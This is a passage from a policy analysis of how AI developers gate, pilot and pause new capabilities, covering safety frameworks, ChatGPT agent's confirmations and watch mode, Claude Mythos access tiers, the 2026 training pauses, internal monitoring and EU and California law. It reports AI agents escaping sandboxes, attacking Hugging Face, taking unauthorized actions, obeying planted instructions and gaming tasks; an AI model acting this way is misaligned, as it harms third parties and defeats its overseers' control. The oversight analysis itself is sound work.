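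Researchers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, although how often a behaviour occurred could change dramatically. Accounting for the reward made their predictions more accurate, and they correctly predicted that changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

The equation also suggests that rare misbehaviour is hard to remove because training seldom has a chance to penalize it. If g stays the same, cutting a behaviour from 10% to 1% of answers takes about seven times as much training as cutting it from 50% to 10%, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes nearly ten times as much as going from 10% to 1%. If the behaviour accounts for most of the variation in scores, g grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, and the last step takes only about three times as much training as the one before it.

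### How much new training would be enough

This method comes closest to estimating how much training a developer needs, but it falls well short. The equation applies to behaviour that appears during training and that the reward penalizes. It doesn't predict whether the improvement will carry over to settings left out of training. None of the other methods estimates how many safety examples a new setting will need.

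A developer could train a model on increasing amounts of safety data, measure its behaviour in the new setting after each increase, and extend the curve. But the curve would apply only to the kind of data used. A developer using Anthropic's test-like scenarios would have estimated that Sonnet 4 needed tens of millions of tokens to reduce its misbehaviour to about 1%, even though three million tokens of advice on other people's dilemmas worked as well.

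## How laboratories hold back or stage new capabilities

Developers cannot reliably forecast coverage gaps, so they also try to limit the damage from unexpected ones. One way is to set gates, which are conditions a developer must meet before it releases a capability or lets more people use it. Some gates depend on what a model can do, and others on who is using it, what the product allows or how far training has gone.

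### Kinds of gate

| Gate | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | The developer tests for a hazardous skill and prepares stronger safeguards before releasing a model that has it | OpenAI's thresholds for help with biological weapons |
| Limited pilot | A small group of ordinary users tries the capability first | The 1,000 subscribers in Anthropic's browser pilot |
| Vetted access | Only people or organizations that the developer has approved can use it | Claude Mythos Preview |
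| Limits in the product | Anyone can use the capability, but the product blocks or interrupts some actions | ChatGPT agent asks before it sends an email |
| Restricted internal use | Staff can use the model only under monitoring or other conditions | OpenAI's long-running model |
| Pause | The developer stops training, use or release until it has fixed a problem | OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 |

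A danger threshold works only if the developer has thought of the danger and can test for it. It also measures skill, whereas a coverage gap concerns how safely a model uses the skills it has. A pilot or a product limit can help even when nobody knows what will go wrong, because it reduces the number of people exposed or the harm one mistake can do.

### What sets off a safety review

The largest developers publish frameworks that explain when they will test a model for severe risks. Developers would find more gaps in safety training if these frameworks required a review whenever a model gained a new input type, a new tool or the ability to work for longer, rather than only when it gained a dangerous skill.

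OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to the broader kind of trigger. It covers changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features". But it applies only if the change means earlier risk reports are no longer reasonably applicable and there is a plausible chance that the model will reach a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI has not set a threshold for the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction, which it studies as a "research category".

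Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. When Google checks for such a change, it considers the kinds of input and output the model handles, its size, and its test scores. Google may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

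Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research. A new kind of input or tool does not by itself trigger an analysis. Nor does a new working style, although Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover some internal models, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously.

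Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft of its own the same month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies and lists Meta, but not xAI, among those that specify how often to test models and when to halt development. These listings don't show whether either company would review a model just because it had gained a new input or tool.

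| Company | Framework and version | Does a new input, tool or working duration trigger a review by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Only if it could bring the model to a danger threshold that existing reports don't address |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No; the triggers are much greater capability or risk |
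| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No, but modality is one factor in deciding |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, first published February 2025 | Unclear |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, first published as a draft February 2025 | Unclear |

The frameworks also set a high threshold for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the harm in the six documented cases came close, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face used skills that the framework tracks. Developers also do safety work that doesn't depend on a danger threshold, as when OpenAI measured the small loss of safety in GPT-4o's voice mode. But the frameworks contain the companies' most explicit promises to withhold a model, and a new capability can create a wide coverage gap without triggering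 those promises.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined several abilities it had previously offered in separate products. The agent could research a question across many websites, control a visual browser, run code in a terminal (a window for typed commands) and read a user's connected accounts, such as Google Drive. Combining these abilities created risks that the separate tools did not. For example, an agent that can open private files and visit a stranger's website might send information from the files to the website.

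OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. The agent asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. This safeguard can still fail if the user approves a request without reading it.

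Other limits applied regardless of how the model behaved. When the agent used the visual browser in a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account, it entered "watch mode", which paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Its terminal could make only simple download requests, for images and certain datasets. These limits reduced risk by removing part of the capability. An agent that stops when its user leaves cannot do long, unattended work in a bank account, so OpenAI did not have to show that it would do such work safely.

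The agent's trained refusals were less consistent. It refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97.0% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling. It refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks such as transferring money between accounts, where a mistake could cost the user a lot. The older version of Operator, based on o3, refused 98% of these. The confirmations and watch mode gave the newer agent a second safeguard.

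Some of the tests were very small. OpenAI tried eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and the agent passed them all. With only eight tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence).

OpenAI also treated the agent as having reached its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which required stronger safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. The new tools made the agent's abilities harder to test, because an agent that can browse may find a test's answers online and score well without being able to work them out.

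OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode, the terminal restrictions and its decision to switch off ChatGPT's memory, but it did not say what test result would justify lifting these limits. Without a stated condition, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a temporary limit ended because the safeguards improved or because users found it annoying.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Vetted access is meant to let defenders prepare before attackers have a similar model.

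About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic thus limited what most people could use the model for, instead of limiting who could use it.

Epoch AI, a research organization, published a review of the public evidence in June 2026, titled *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The first finding supports Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. It also suggests that a head start could last about seven months, the time other developers on the same trend would take to catch up.

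The benefit defenders get from a head start is limited by how fast they can repair software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

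Anthropic has since made the two levels of access permanent. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

These gates deal with people who might misuse the model, but do much less about what the model does on its own or when following planted instructions. Without added safeguards, Mythos 5 often obeyed planted instructions in Anthropic's browser test, and it took unauthorized actions even when its user was the UK AI Security Institute.

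### The case for early, limited release

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and learning from how people use each one. Real users try things that testers don't think of, and a weak model's mistakes usually do less damage than a strong model's. A developer that waited for a much more capable model before releasing anything would face all the problems at once. Experience gives this argument some support. OpenAI noticed calculator hacking only after it released GPT-5.1, and Anthropic trained better defences using attacks from its browser pilot and later deployment.

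A small release can reveal common failures with little harm. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent ten tasks, and it does something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks. That would produce about ten harmful actions, enough for the developer to notice a problem. With ten million people, the same use would produce about 100,000.

A rarer failure, such as one that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, would probably not appear in the pilot. The chance of seeing it in 10,000 tasks is only about 10%, but it would occur about 1,000 times among the ten million users. Limits on irreversible actions are therefore still needed to protect people from failures that the pilot was too small to reveal.

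The argument for early release also assumes that a weak model's problems resemble those of its successors. A weaker model may seem safe only because it lacks an ability, as GPT-3.5 did when it could not understand requests encoded in Base64. Developers learn most from early release about abilities that a model already has in a weaker form, and much less about what will happen when a model first becomes able to do something.

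### Costs to users and bystanders

People who use a new product may not know they are helping to test it, and some of those harmed never used it. The women and children in the photographs Grok altered had not agreed to be part of an experiment, and Hugging Face was not a participant in OpenAI's hacking test.

A pilot with informed volunteers partly addresses this objection, especially if the developer limits the damage the capability can do to others. It helps less when harm builds up slowly or when vulnerable users are most at risk. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot may not report a problem, and the developer may not recognize one until long after release. Iterative deployment is easiest to defend when failures are visible, small and reversible.

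### Competition between developers

A company that tests for longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic gave a related reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, it had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

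Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in one situation, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

The think tank GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, on balance, honesty about these constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the changes and how other companies react. The revised policy may be more honest, but it gives outsiders fewer firm promises to hold the company to.

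All three of the most detailed frameworks take rivals' behaviour into account:

- OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer.
- Google may consider whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.
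- Anthropic needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to oversee the company, if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if many companies reason this way, standards could fall step by step. Each company could cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own, and the lower level would become the standard for later comparisons. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's slows this process but does not rule it out.

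### Models used inside the company

Restrictions on public release do not cover models that staff already use. In 2026, several of the most serious failures occurred during internal use and testing. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI says that models inside laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan also suspects that published tests have not represented how people use the models.

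The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to outside releases, though its rules on automated research and misaligned behaviour also cover high-risk internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with "High" hacking ability. Anthropic must analyse a riskier internal model within 30 days of recognizing the risk, so staff may already be using the model.

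Both OpenAI and Anthropic have added internal checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review process before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

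### Weights that anyone can download

Most restrictions on new capabilities work only while the developer controls the model. Watch mode, account checks and filters run on the developer's computers, and the developer can tighten them when something goes wrong. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies without those protections or retrain the model to refuse fewer requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

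Someone who downloads DeepSeek's R1 does not automatically get the controls outside the model that raised its score in the company's multilingual safety test. A safety gap discovered after release also remains in every copy whose owner doesn't update it.

Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new review. Google's framework allows publication if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Open weights have safety benefits, since outside researchers used them for much of the work on refusal directions and tool calls. But iterative deployment depends on being able to correct mistakes, and a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. It therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before starting a pilot.

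### The pauses of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. "Critical" is the highest level in the company's framework. For cybersecurity, it includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

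OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had already restricted models' ability to run code after the Hugging Face attack. Many tasks involving Astra remained paused until the company could move them to more secure systems.

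The company used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and monitoring. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

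OpenAI also said it was increasing "training coverage" for behaviour that could cause harm when models interact with outside systems. A pause can narrow a gap in coverage if it leads to new safety training, but not if the laboratory only adds external restrictions, which leave the model's behaviour unchanged. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much training it added or how much the models improved.

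In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but eleven days after the warning about Astra, the update was still only planned. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI has since released Astra. The threshold led to delays and new safeguards, but OpenAI had to work out part of its response after the dangerous capabilities had appeared.

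Gioino recounts that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a sandbox and paused training again. Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions (Axios, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that, starting in April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and that it had blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Safety experts welcomed these steps, but some told Fortune that the companies needed to do more.

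On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Under its policy, this means that AI may be helping to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this judgment on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest release, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. A threshold based on expected progress gives earlier warning than one based on tests of finished models.

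Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article describes some staff who thought the problem was fixable, others who wanted training to stop, and some who were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The accounts suggest that people who know the models well also doubt the release gates, but because they are anonymous, they can't establish how dangerous the models are.

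On 30 November Anthropic announced a further delay, which news organizations described differently. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a training delay, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Unlike a delay in pretraining, a pause in releases also holds back models that are already finished.

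Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. This is slight evidence that a pause need not frighten investors, though one day's share price is a poor guide to how many customers a company would lose during a longer pause. Nolan also notes that criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community was growing at the time of the announcement.

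### Outside checks on the companies' claims

Holding back a capability until certain conditions are met works only if someone judges correctly whether they have been met, and in most cases the developer makes that judgment itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the framework clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate" for the risk of misaligned models. One complaint is that the framework generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of Google's latest version, also finds an overall improvement but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

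Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The company's trustees can request a review in other cases. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to admit outside evaluators for longer periods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will work from a secure site to assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include rules on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators,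 after committing to give them employee-like access.

These evaluators could check claims that outsiders must now take on trust, such as what a company's safety training covers. However, they work inside the companies under arrangements that the companies helped to write. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. He opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

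### Legal duties when a model changes

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both apply to new models and to changes in existing ones. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both laws.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that releases such a model, or a "substantially modified version" of one, must publish a transparency report by the time of release. The report must list the languages and kinds of output the model supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and follow their own published safety frameworks. They must regularly send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use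 of their models.

SB 53 doesn't define how large a change must be to count as substantial. A new voice mode might qualify. If it did, the developer would have to report the new output, but wouldn't have to show that the model's refusals had carried over to it. The law makes it easier for outsiders to look for such gaps, but doesn't require the developer to find them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

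Companies that follow the code must update their risk report to the EU's AI Office when a change materially undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include further training, more computing power during use and access to additional tools. If a company makes the change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Under its own framework, Google uses nearly the same test to decide when a later version needs another assessment.

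| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Change that counts | One that materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | A substantial modification |
| What the developer must do | Reassess the risks and update its report to the AI Office | Publish a transparency report |
| Deadline | Before a deliberate change reaches the market | Before or at release |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

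The code is the clearest rule in force that connects a new tool to a new safety review, but it focuses on large-scale dangers, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A browser agent that sometimes deletes a user's email would probably not require a new assessment unless the same weakness could contribute to one of those dangers.

### The EU's research exemption

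The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that, because of the exemption, the Act does not cover those tests.

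There are also arguments that the exemption does not apply. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on real companies' systems. But the Act's definition of such testing involves using a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit well with an agent escaping from one. The Act also requires providers to deal with systemic risks from the development, sale and use of their most capable models. The duty to deal with development risks would have little effect if every event during development were exempt.

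Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. It best fits the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release that model. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI released it that month. A company could hardly argue that a released model was still in development merely because it was being tested again.

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. If the exemption covers the companies' tests, the Act's duties would not apply to an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face until its developer put it on the market or into service.
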